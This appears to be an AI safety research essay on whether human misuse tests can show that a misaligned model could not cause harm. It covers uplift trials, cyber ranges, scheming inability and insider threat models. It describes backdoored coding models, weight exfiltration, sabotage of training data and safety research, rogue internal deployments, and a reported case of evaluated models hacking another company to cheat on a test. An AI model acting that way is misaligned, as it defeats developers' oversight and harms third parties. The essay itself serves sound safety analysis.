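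A should lie within U because a person who has the model can delegate to it. They can give it a goal and some tools, then leave it alone, and it achieves on their orders whatever it would have achieved for its own purposes. The person can also step in when the model gets stuck, so U should, if anything, be larger than A. For instance, if a model completes two stages of a break-in but fails at the third, a skilled hacker who delegated the job may be able to complete the third by hand.

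Stated this way, the premise is close to a logical truth, provided that the person and the model are attempting the same thing with the same resources, and that U includes everything the person could do. In practice, a developer never observes U, only what certain people did with a model during a study, which can be much less.

### The same pathway and the same access

Shah and colleagues limit their claim to harm that a model causes through its hacking ability. A model that can't hack may still be able to talk an official into something disastrous, so the developer has to carry the argument from misuse to misalignment separately for each pathway. Even within hacking, a model may take a different route from a human attacker. A criminal usually has to break into the target's network, while a model that writes software for the target company is already inside it.

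That difference in access can matter more than a difference in skill. In August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market within 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. No one planned the harm, and causing it took no special skill. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* cites this incident and the CrowdStrike failure as evidence that access to a privileged channel can be enough to cause severe harm when ordinary checks fail. The more access an attacker has, the less skill the attack requires. If a skilled outsider fails to do damage with a model, this shows that the model's skill is insufficient with an outsider's access, but the same skill might be sufficient with an insider's.

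DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro covered "internal deployment", but the reviewers could not tell whether this meant use by a few research teams or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Search and Gmail. The scope determines which human test would be a fair comparison. Testing a volunteer who has a chat window and a $1,000 budget is a poor way to assess a model that can change the code of a phone operating system.

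Access also includes time and computing power. Clymer and colleagues want inability arguments to hold even for models on unmonitored servers with substantial computing resources. A study that gives its participants one copy of a model for an afternoon falls well short of that standard and of what a model could have if it escaped its developer's control. Comparing the permissions of the person and the model on the day of release is not enough either, because a highly autonomous system could gain access that nobody meant to give it, as Balesni and colleagues note.

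### Whether people get the most out of a model

Delegation gives a person all of the model's capabilities only if the person knows when to delegate. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, describe a common assumption that a person and an AI together should do better than either alone, since "otherwise, they would just use the best of the two". The delegation premise relies on a weaker version of this assumption, that the combination should do no worse than the AI alone.

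A person and an AI working together often do worse than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and 2023, that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They report the differences between averages in standard deviations (Hedges' g). The combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). In tasks where the AI outperformed the people, the combination did about half a standard deviation worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In spotting fake hotel reviews, for example, an AI system was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent, and people advised by the AI 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to trust it.

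These experiments did not directly test delegation, though. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision, and only three experiments divided the work between the person and the AI in advance. The experiments show that people who could have relied entirely on the AI's answers often didn't, even when that would have been best, but they don't show that a person who hands over the whole job gets less than the model could achieve alone.

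The same thing happened with biological tasks that matter for misuse. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people with little or no experience of biology up to 13 hours per task, and let some of them use several leading models of mid-2025. The models raised participants' accuracy from about 5 to over 17 per cent. But on a test of molecular biology, people with models scored 0.253 on average, while the models alone scored 0.492. On another set of laboratory questions, the scores were 0.422 and 0.605. A developer who looked only at the participants' molecular biology score would see about half of what the models could do. Most participants (83 per cent) tried to check the models' answers, and those who deferred to the models more tended to do better.

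Skill in using a model is therefore as important as knowledge of the subject. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial in a physical laboratory, found no significant benefit from AI models on its main sequence of tasks. So few participants completed the sequence, with or without a model, that the result is weak evidence either way. The researchers suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, and that four hours of training may have been too little. Results like these make it essential that Shah and colleagues' claim specifies a skilled human.

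People can also learn to work better with a model. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues and finds that most of the experiments gave participants little chance to learn from their mistakes. Human–AI combinations tended to do better in studies that gave participants feedback on their performance, though the evidence is tentative because few experiments varied this directly. A real hacker gets such feedback constantly, because an attack on a server either works or fails. Over several weeks, that hacker would probably learn which jobs to leave to the model, and would come closer to the true limit of U than a volunteer does in a short study.

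A developer can guard against clumsy users by also running the model by itself and counting the better result. This is sensible, but it measures A directly, so the developer no longer needs delegation to connect the two sets. It also doesn't show whether the model tries as hard in a test as it would when pursuing its own aim.

Refusals cause a related problem. In one task, Zhang and colleagues scored a model's refusal as zero. That score is reasonable for measuring what users get from a commercial product, but it is not evidence that the model can't do the task. So U has to be what a person could do with the *unrestricted* model.

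### No uplift does not mean no ability

Many misuse studies report uplift, the improvement a model brings to a person's performance. A hacker who can already break into a power company's network would gain nothing from an equally skilled model except perhaps some time. A study of that hacker would find no uplift in skill, even though the model could carry out the break-in alone.

In this example A lies within U, as the delegation premise requires, but U already contains the catastrophe because the hacker could cause it unaided. A finding of no uplift shows only that the model adds nothing to what the person can already do. It rules out dangerous ability in the model only if the person could not cause the harm without the model.

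This makes it hard for the developer to choose participants. Amateurs can't cause the harm unaided, so their failure with the model is at least some evidence about the model, but they may fail because they use it badly. Experts use it better, but some of them can cause the harm without it, so the developer can't separate the model's contribution from theirs. Shah and colleagues avoid this problem by making an absolute claim, that the skilled person with the model *cannot cause harm*. If skilled people can already cause a harm by themselves, that condition is never met, and the developer has to test the model alone.

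### Why the inference does not run backwards

A model too weak to cause a catastrophe by itself may still be dangerous in human hands, because a person can supply whatever the model lacks. Suppose an attack requires a plan, some specialist knowledge and a week of work in a laboratory. A chatbot that has the knowledge but can't do physical work or manage long projects will fail on its own. So will a patient person who has a laboratory but lacks the knowledge, though the two may succeed together.

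Shevlane and colleagues noted in 2023 that a user can supply capabilities that a model lacks, and that the model might also outsource them to other people, such as crowdworkers (people who do small paid jobs online), or to other AI systems. Their list of dangerous capabilities includes helping to build a biological weapon "with human assistance". A test of the model alone would miss this capability.

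The experiments on human and AI teams also support the point. Vaccaro and colleagues found that when people were better than the AI at a task, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46). In one experiment on classifying pictures of birds, the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 81 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. The analysis probably understates what teams can do, because it could include only tasks that people and AI systems had also tried separately. A task that neither could complete alone, such as the laboratory attack, would not have qualified.

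Zhang and colleagues found such a gain on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult short-answer questions. People with models scored 0.278, while the best model alone scored 0.211. Cheating could explain part of the difference, since some questions were available in full online and a few participants found them. The researchers stopped collecting data on that test early for this reason.

So when a person working with a model fails a test, that can, under the right conditions, be evidence that neither a malicious user nor a misaligned model could cause the harm, whereas a failure by the model alone is evidence only about the model acting alone. A developer who has run only automated tests and wants to rule out misuse must also show that no plausible user could fill the gaps in the model's abilities. This is easier to show if the model fails at every step of an attack, since the user would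 have to be able to do the whole thing anyway, than if it fails at only one step, which many users may be able to do.

The asymmetry also limits what a developer can conclude about a misaligned model, because the model might hire people to do physical work it can't do itself, such as by paying a laboratory to run experiments. A must include what the model could do with people it hires or deceives. Otherwise, the argument covers only a model that gets no help from anyone.

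### A criminal and a misaligned model together

Some people could give that help knowingly. A misaligned system might recruit a criminal to smuggle out its weights, for example. Clymer and colleagues mention another case, in which AI systems work with bad actors to develop weapons of mass destruction. Both parties then have bad intentions, and each may supply what the other lacks.

Testing a skilled, willing person together with an unrestricted model already covers part of the danger that a misaligned model recruits a criminal. Who had the idea doesn't change what the two can do together. If the tested pair fails, a criminal with the same skills and resources won't succeed just because the model made the first approach, even if the criminal and the model want different things.

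A misuse test doesn't cover a misaligned model's accomplice who has something the test participant lacked. A model that can choose its accomplice might look for a technician with a working login at the power company, and few misuse studies recruit people like that. The model may also have access of its own. In the example of the stolen weights, a model running inside the company might be able to reach the weights but have nowhere to send them, while the criminal has a server but no way into the company. The criminal would fail a misuse test run from outside the company, and the model would fail a test run without a server to receive the files. Neither result rules out the two succeeding together, because neither test combined access to the weights with a server to receive them.

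The developer can deal with this by testing the person and the model together, with the combined access of both. A cautious developer already assumes that the model is misaligned, and can likewise assume that it has found and won over an accomplice. The tests then only need to measure what the two could do. This assumption makes the inability argument harder to establish, since the worst plausible accomplice is an insider with a great deal of access.

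DeepMind's published framework treats misuse, misalignment and the automation of AI research as separate risks, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* observes that it does not cover combinations of them. The reviewers could not establish whether the safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro was supposed to cover a person who misuses a scheming model. Shah and colleagues expect that using the safeguards against misuse and misalignment together will still help in mixed cases, but they leave safeguards designed for combinations to future work. Using both sets together has a weakness, because one defence against a malicious user is the model's refusal to help, and a misaligned model that needs an accomplice will not refuse. An inability argument doesn't rely on refusals, so cooperation between the user and the model weakens it less.

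A malicious person can also create the dangerous behaviour instead of being recruited to help with it. Shah and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained coding models to insert security flaws only when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The models kept doing so even after further training to make them helpful, honest and harmless. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained like this could plant flaws in critical software even if it couldn't come up with the plan on its own, so an argument that it can't scheme would not cover it. They suggest that the developer could fill this gap by showing that nobody had tampered with the training data, that controls would catch the harmful behaviour, or that the model couldn't cause harm even after such training. The last of these is a harm inability argument, which covers the malicious person, the model and that person's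 altered version of the model.

### What the transfer requires

The table lists the conditions under which a model's failure on a misuse test is also evidence that it couldn't cause the same harm if misaligned, and what goes wrong when each condition doesn't hold. The last row covers a model with an accomplice.

| Condition | What breaks if it fails |
|---|---|
| The test covers the pathway that the model would take | A model that can't hack may still cause the harm by persuasion or some other route |
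| The person has at least as much access as the model, including time and computing power | An insider's permissions may let the model succeed with skills that were useless to an outsider |
| The person gets as much out of the model as the model would put into its own aims | The joint score is too low, and the model may do better alone |
| The model does not refuse during the test | A low score may reflect refusals and not a lack of ability |
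| The person and the model fail outright, as opposed to the model merely giving no uplift | A model as able as the expert who uses it passes the test |
| The developer argues from the person with the model to the model alone, and not the other way round | A person may supply the hands, the plan or the materials that the model lacked |
| The person and the model are tested with the skills and access that a model and its accomplice could combine | Each may fail separately, yet the two may succeed together |

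## Which test results carry over from human users to a model acting alone

Few tests meet all of these conditions. Developers draw most of their evidence from knowledge questions, trials comparing people with and without a model, red-teaming by experts, and tests in which a model works alone as an agent. A poor result means different things on different kinds of test, and it can be good evidence about malicious users but weak evidence about a misaligned model.

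### Knowledge questions

Knowledge questions are the easiest test to run, because a computer can mark the answers. If a model can't answer basic questions about growing viruses, and isn't just refusing, it can't teach a novice to grow one, and it would lack the same knowledge if it tried to grow one for its own purposes. A poor score is evidence about both misuse and misalignment, and the developer doesn't have to assume anything about how well people delegate.

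The evidence from a failed knowledge test is weaker if the missing knowledge is easy to get elsewhere. An expert user already has it and may want the model for other work, such as analysing data. A model with a web browser can look it up, so a test without a browser provides little evidence about an agent that has one.

The larger problem is that the best models no longer do badly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models were rapidly overtaking expert baselines. According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, models in AISI's 2025 results outscored experts on a variety of biology and chemistry tests and on some troubleshooting tasks.

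A developer whose model passes a knowledge test can still argue that knowledge is not enough. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* points out that experts write many of the questions in technical language, so novices may get less out of a model than its score suggests. This limitation doesn't apply to a misaligned model, which doesn't need a novice to ask it the right question.

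### Uplift and ability

An uplift trial compares people who have a model with people who don't. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, models helped novices most on a coding task, where the average score was 0.778 with models and 0.167 without. But on a long written virology exercise, participants with models scored 0.534 and those without scored 0.582, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

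The virology result is evidence that the models added little for these people on this exercise, but not that the models were bad at virology, since people with only internet search already scored well above half.

A model can give an expert no measured uplift on a task and still be able to do the task alone. Suppose an expert hacker can break into 6 out of 10 networks, spending 20 hours on each, and a model can break into the same 6 by itself at $100 per attempt. If an evaluator gives the model to the expert and counts break-ins, the total is still 6 out of 10, so the measured uplift is zero.

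In a 40-hour week, the expert can attack two networks and break into 1.2 of them on average. Someone with $10,000 can have the model attack 100 networks in the same week and expect to get into 60, as many as 50 experts would. A misaligned model with the same computing budget could do this without any human attacker. These times and costs are close to AISI's estimates. AISI estimates that one of its simulated attacks would take a human expert about 20 hours, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of one long attempt by either of two Anthropic models at roughly $85.

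The example shows zero uplift only because the evaluator counts break-ins alone and the expert and the model fail on the same networks. Recording hours as well would have shown that the expert finished much sooner with the model. If the expert's and the model's failures were independent, at least one of them would get into 84 per cent of the networks (1 − 0.4²), and the trial would show clear uplift. A trial is therefore least likely to reveal a model's ability when the model and the participants are good at exactly the same things.

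The opposite error is also possible, since a model that couldn't complete a task alone may still help a person a great deal. So the size of the uplift doesn't set an upper or lower limit on what the model can do by itself. Developers who want to use an uplift trial as evidence about misalignment need to report absolute success rates and add a third condition, in which the model works without a person. Goemans and colleagues, whose template defines danger in terms of uplift, wrote in 2024 that autonomous attacks by a model were still speculative, and left them to later research.

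### Novices in a real laboratory

The largest published uplift trial in a physical biology laboratory, by Hong and colleagues, ran from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Its 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use AI models and the internet, and 76 to a group that could use only the internet. The trial had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

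The five tasks modelled the construction of a virus from its known genetic sequence, known as reverse genetics. For safety, the researchers used harmless materials and tasks that did not together form a dangerous procedure. They gave participants a goal for each task, and participants had to work out the procedure, pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones, and operate the equipment without instruction. Participants could try each task as often as they liked.

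The group with AI could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block some questions. Everyone had four hours of training in using such models before the statistician assigned the groups. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The researchers had decided in advance to judge the result by how many participants completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 participants with models did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The table gives the success rate of the group with models divided by that of the other group, so a figure above 1 means the group with models did better.

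| Task | What participants had to do | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | Measure out very small volumes accurately | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture (core) | Keep human cells alive and multiplying through three transfers | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning (core) | Assemble two specified rings of DNA without errors | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | Make a harmless virus in human cells | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
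| RNA quantification | Measure how much of a given RNA a sample contains | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | Complete every core task | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but the intervals are wide. The last interval is compatible with the models cutting people's chances of success to a quarter of what they would otherwise be, or more than doubling them. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

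The secondary results lean towards a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8 per cent of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7 and 62.5 per cent (P = 0.025). The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average. The researchers tested several secondary outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests, so these results should be read with some caution.

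Hong and colleagues also divided the four tasks after micropipetting into 22 steps. For 21 of those steps, a larger share of the group with AI models reached the step. They also combined all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the low success rates. They estimated that AI assistance multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

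The participants' own behaviour may explain part of the disappointing result. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. About 40 per cent of those with access to models never uploaded a picture to one, though many of the tasks depended on what cells or equipment looked like. But people who used the models more did no better at cell culture, so more use alone would probably not have been enough. In the cloning task, the models often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials.

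### Which inability the trial supports

The trial supports the narrow claim that chatting with mid-2025 models for eight weeks did not enable people with almost no laboratory experience to do this work reliably, even in a fully equipped laboratory with all the materials provided. Providing the materials strengthens the claim, because a real novice would have to obtain them. But a real attacker might have more than eight weeks and, unlike the participants, would not have to stop studying at the end of each session.

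Nine people in the trial completed the core sequence, five of them without any AI, so the trial doesn't show that even novices are unable to do the work. It supports a narrower claim about added risk: the models did not make success much more common, though the result doesn't rule out that they doubled the success rate.

The result doesn't extend to experts, who are better at judging a model's answers. Hong and colleagues suggest that this may be why other studies have found AI useful to professional researchers. The result also doesn't extend to the models of late 2026. The newest model in the trial was Claude Opus 4.1, which was added in the final week. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. They mention newer systems with specialised biological training that make far fewer errors in sequence analysis, which held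 participants back in the cloning task.

The trial is even weaker evidence about a misaligned model. Like the chatbot in the trial, such a model would have to rely on people for physical work. But the novice in the trial was in charge and decided when to consult the chatbot, whereas a model pursuing its own aim could draw up the plan, ask for photographs at every stage and insist that its helper repeat a failed step. It would also have little reason to recruit a novice when it could pay a trained technician.

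The errors in the cloning task come closest to evidence of what the models themselves can't do. If a model can't identify the right DNA fragments, it can't give a technician a correct order list either. But these errors occurred in conversations with novices, and a model with sequence-analysis software and time to check its work might have avoided them. Researchers would have to give the cloning problem directly to a model with those tools to find out.

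### When experts do the testing

Of the tests in which people use a model, expert red-teaming gives the best evidence about misalignment. Specialists use the model to get as close as they can to causing the harm. They are less likely than novices to miss what the model can do, so their results come closer to the most a skilled person could achieve with an unrestricted model. If they fail completely despite having enough time and access, neither a typical criminal nor the model alone is likely to succeed by the same route.

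If a virologist reports only that a chatbot offered nothing new, this shows that the model gave no uplift, but not whether it could do the work alone. To assess that, the developer should ask which steps the model got wrong and whether the virologist had to correct them.

Outright failure is also hard to observe in biology, since nobody would let a red team make a dangerous pathogen as a test. Biologists can judge a written plan, but a plan that looks correct may fail in the laboratory for reasons the text doesn't show. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It contrasts this result with the trial by Hong and colleagues, in which people had to do the laboratory work and the benefit was small and uncertain.

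In cybersecurity, experts can attack the actual target software because they can install it on their own machines. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes expert-led assessments of the company's model GPT-6 Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The model found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. One attack ran commands on the host computer as soon as the browser opened a file, and another gave an ordinary user account full control of the machine.

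When a model succeeds with experts leading the work, it is unclear how much the experts contributed, so the success is weaker evidence about a model acting alone than a failure would have been. OpenAI also ran automated tests. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attack code for known flaws in the software that runs scripts in the Chrome browser. OpenAI suspected that Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, so it built another test from 20 more recent ones. During that test, Astra discovered and used two previously unknown flaws.

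Because of the finding about Astra's hacking ability, OpenAI concluded that it had to guard against both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. This reverses the reasoning of a shared inability argument, in which the lack of one capability is used to rule out both dangers.

### Models alone on simulated networks

AISI tests models as autonomous attackers on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks with deliberate weaknesses. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network with about 20 machines, and attacking it takes 32 steps, which the model must complete without human help. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a new version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The same version was the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower",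 which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts.

Two months later, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer was about to make the weights public. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 still completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

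Kimi K3 did not run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome in ExploitBench, in any of 41 trials. The best models did so in 20 of 41 on average. Yet Kimi K3 could get through the cyber range without that skill, as the range has weaker defences than a modern browser. An evaluator who had only the ExploitBench result might have wrongly concluded that the model could not do harm by hacking. ExploitBench would have been the wrong proxy for an attack on a small, badly protected company, because it is harder than the attack.

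A failure on a range can also have more than one cause. GLM-5.2, another Chinese model with public weights, got to step 11 of "The Last Ones" and then stalled. AISI notes that the record of steps doesn't show whether a stalled model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. A developer who wants to cover both misuse and misalignment needs to know which it was. If the problem was planning, the model would fail alone, but even an amateur might keep it on track. An amateur couldn't make up for missing hacking skill, though an expert might.

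The ranges make some things easier than in reality. The model starts with access to the network, no defenders respond, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. Failing under these conditions is therefore stronger evidence of inability than failing in a realistic attack, and succeeding is weaker evidence of danger. Starting with access is unrealistic for most criminals, who first have to get in, but more realistic for a misaligned model that already works inside a company.

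*AgentCyberRange* (June 2026), an academic project that built an open set of ranges, found that leading AI systems could break into machines and extend their access, but not reliably. They overlooked hidden points of entry, performed inconsistently from run to run, and often failed in the long chains of actions that follow a first break-in. They also fell for decoys and left traces that would warn a defender. The missed entry points are evidence of inability, but the traces are better evidence for a control argument because they matter only if somebody is watching and can respond.

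Inconsistent test results are less reassuring about misuse than they look, because a criminal who attacks hundreds of small companies needs to succeed only occasionally. They may be more reassuring about misalignment, since a misaligned model may have to succeed against one particular target, such as its developer, and early failures could reveal its intentions. But the developer would again be relying partly on detection.

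The tests also make models look weaker than they are by limiting how many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) they can use. AISI limits each range attempt to 100 million tokens and found that performance would probably still improve beyond that. Its shorter tests have a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Without that limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can no longer calculate how long a task they can handle. A low score shows only that the model couldn't do the task within the limit. A state could use far more tokens, and so could a misaligned model with access to its developer's computers.

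By the autumn of 2026, tests on real systems showed further gains. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The 140 failures would support an inability argument only if the developer showed that a catastrophe required solving the kind of challenges Astra failed.

### Biology compared with cyber

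One test can cover both misuse and misalignment far better in cybersecurity than in biology. A cyberattack consists mostly of commands to computers, which are the same whether a criminal requests them or the model chooses to issue them. If a model can complete an attack alone, a criminal can get it to do so by typing a request, and a misaligned model can do so unprompted. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to help them cheat on the evaluation.

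A model's failure when acting alone is weaker evidence of what a person could do with its help than its success is, because the person may supply the step that the model can't do. In cybersecurity, evaluators can check this with little extra work by rerunning the same attack on the same range, either starting the model past the step where it stalled or letting an expert do that step. The results with and without a helper then come from the same task and scoring method, so the developer can compare them directly.

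In biology, misuse and misalignment need different tests because someone has to do the physical work. CSIS recommends measuring separately how far each kind of actor is from being able to cause harm, given the expertise, equipment and materials it already has. A novice is still far from being able to cause biological harm, but a well-equipped laboratory may be close enough that a model that removes one remaining obstacle could make a large difference.

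CSIS describes work published in 2026 in which researchers used AI models to generate thousands of candidate genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They synthesised and tested nearly 300 and recovered 16 working viruses. The work required expert researchers, specially trained models, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening. CSIS takes these requirements as a reason to doubt that malicious novices or AI agents acting on their own will soon be able to make biological weapons.

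That inference is reasonable for an agent that gets no help, but a misaligned model could try to hire people. Because every biological pathway open to the model requires a person to do the physical work, the developer can use the same kind of test for both dangers, in which a skilled person works with the model. The trials so far have mostly tested novices, who chose for themselves when to follow the model's advice. A test that also covered misalignment would put the model in charge of trained technicians, give it a budget for materials and laboratory services, and check whether it could get the technicians to produce a harmless virus.

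## Dangers from a misaligned model that misuse tests leave out

Misuse tests mostly cover what an outside criminal might want from a model, such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. A misaligned model could also do damage inside the company that built it. For example, a model that prepares training data for its successor could tamper with the data so that the successor is harder to control. An outside criminal can't reach that data, so the usual misuse tests don't show whether the model could do this.

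### What a model can reach from inside a company

A model that works inside a company already has an account there, and employees expect it to make changes. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Google DeepMind uses its Gemini models to write, review and maintain its programming tools, including some that safety depends on. Some leading developers also plan to have AI systems do safety research.

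Balesni and colleagues describe seven ways scheming could cause harm. In four of them, the model acts against its own developer: it deceives its testers, disables the controls on it or copies its weights elsewhere, corrupts a successor's training data, or falsifies safety research.

Such damage can take a long time to show. DeepMind's external reviewers described "precursor pathways", in which a current model slightly weakens the company's safeguards and a more capable successor exploits the weakness months or years later. They rated the plausibility of these pathways as low to moderate but rising. If they are right, a developer can't base an inability argument only on today's model being too weak to cause a catastrophe. The model would only need to be able to introduce small faults, so the safety case has to include damage to the safeguards in its list of harms.

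A model may also help produce the evidence about its own safety, which *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* treats as a separate danger. For example, a coding agent might write the tests for its own code, the notes that explain its changes to a reviewer, or the software that looks for faults. The paper proposes giving such material no weight unless someone establishes the same facts independently.

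A company might give each copy of a model only the permissions it needs for one job, but if many copies could communicate, their combined permissions might come close to those of an administrator of the whole network. The reviewers who raise this possibility point out that companies designed their existing oversight with a lone human insider in mind. They don't claim that current models can coordinate in this way.

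In early 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a pilot assessment of the risks from misaligned agents inside AI companies, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It examined the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), these agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that run on their own without people knowing. Such a deployment is well short of a catastrophe, but a developer would find it hard to argue that agents like these couldn't start one, and would have to show that they couldn't go on to cause serious harm.

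### Three capabilities to add to the tests

Developers already test whether models can help with weapons, hack, persuade people, act autonomously and do AI research. Concern about misuse often motivated these tests, but Balesni and colleagues want them in a safety case about scheming too. They add three capabilities that misuse tests don't usually cover, and don't consider the list complete.

Sabotage of AI systems means planting flaws in a developer's or customer's systems that are serious enough to affect how secure a model is, how well people can control it, or how it tends to behave. Hacking tests are a poor measure of this ability because most of them require the model to get past a defence, while a model that maintains a company's software already has permission to change it. To sabotage that software, the model needs to write a change that looks useful but does harm. A model could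 be good at this and bad at breaking into computers, since developers train it to write plausible code.

Sabotage of AI research means misleading researchers about their results. A model might convincingly fake the outcome of an evaluation, leave negative findings out of a safety report, or talk a researcher out of a precaution. The immediate result is only a false belief, such as that a new model is safe to release, so it is hard to say how capable of sabotage a model must be before the inability argument fails. Balesni and colleagues cite a significant delay to safety research as an example of an unacceptable outcome, but there is no natural point at which a delay becomes significant, as there is when a break-in succeeds.

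Targeted high-stakes persuasion means getting particular people to take extreme actions, by coercion if necessary. The targets might be political leaders, company executives, military officials or people who handle weapons of mass destruction. The average shift in opinion among a thousand volunteers who talk to a chatbot is weak evidence about whether it could get one chief executive to relax the company's safety tests, and nobody can test that on real chief executives and generals. The external reviewers report that in one of DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions 35 to 56 per cent of the time without detection. Persuading a general to misuse a weapon is presumably much harder, but the result makes it difficult to assume that models lack the underlying skill.

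These capabilities also matter for misuse. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that many of their scenarios could also be caused by a dishonest insider, or by people and AI systems working together. An employee who wanted to corrupt the company's training data could ask a model for help. A test that gave a skilled person both the model and an employee's permissions would therefore be relevant to both misuse and misalignment. Misuse tests leave these dangers out largely because their designers have an outsider in mind.

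### Unable to do the damage, or unable to plan it

A developer could address these dangers by arguing either that the model lacks the skill to do the damage (harm inability) or that it can't form and carry out a covert plan (scheming inability).

To argue for harm inability, the developer has to list the harms and test for each one, or for some skill that several of them require. To argue for scheming inability, the developer has to test for one ability, which Balesni and colleagues call scheming reasoning. A model with this ability, when given a goal and a strong incentive to scheme, can infer that someone with opposing goals oversees it and can affect whether it succeeds. It can also infer that it would do better by cooperating for a while, by escaping or disabling the oversight, or by changing what its overseers want, and it can act on that conclusion.

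A misaligned model that couldn't reason well enough to scheme would pursue its aims openly, where people could notice and correct it. That inability would therefore block sabotage, faked research and the manipulation of officials, as well as harms nobody has thought of that also depend on scheming.

Shah and colleagues also see it as an advantage that inability arguments specific to misalignment don't depend on a particular kind of harm, but they expect models to pass the relevant tests earlier. To scheme, a model needs to understand its own situation, plan, and work out what other people know and want, and these general abilities also make it a better assistant. The reviewers of DeepMind's case called this a fundamental concern because, between rounds of safety tests, the developer is working to give the model abilities that the safety case assumes it lacks. In November 2024, Balesni and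 colleagues thought the leading models were already on the verge of being able to reason in this way, though only in a form that people could easily oversee with some effort.

Models could learn to scheme before or after they become able to cause a particular harm. Suppose they learn to scheme in 2025 and to sabotage a large cloud service in 2028. Sabotage by scheming requires both abilities, so the developer can rely on scheming inability until 2025 and on harm inability until 2028. If the dates were reversed, scheming inability would last longer. But a general claim of harm inability fails as soon as models can cause the easiest of the many possible harms.

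Balesni and colleagues allow both arguments to be made for a single setting. A model with superhuman powers of persuasion can't use them if its only job is to sort documents into categories and it can't write anything else. A model that can scheme only by writing out its reasoning can't scheme where it isn't allowed to write it out. Such arguments are easier to make, but they depend on the developer's restrictions, which a thief who copied the weights would not keep in place.

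A model's inability to scheme doesn't protect against a person who supplies the plan. That person could tell the model which steps to take or train it to take them, as researchers did with the coding models that inserted security flaws when the prompt gave a certain year. Balesni and colleagues add that another AI system could do the training. A developer that runs several models would therefore have to consider whether a strong model could train a weak one to carry out its plan, even if the weak one can't scheme.

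### A case in which both arguments fail

Balesni and colleagues imagine a company that wants to use an AI agent to prepare training data for specialised models for its business customers, such as one that turns invoices into spreadsheets. The agent can do tasks that would take a research engineer six to eight hours, and it can read the company's code and internal messages. The danger is that the agent alters the data so that a customer's model misdirects payments.

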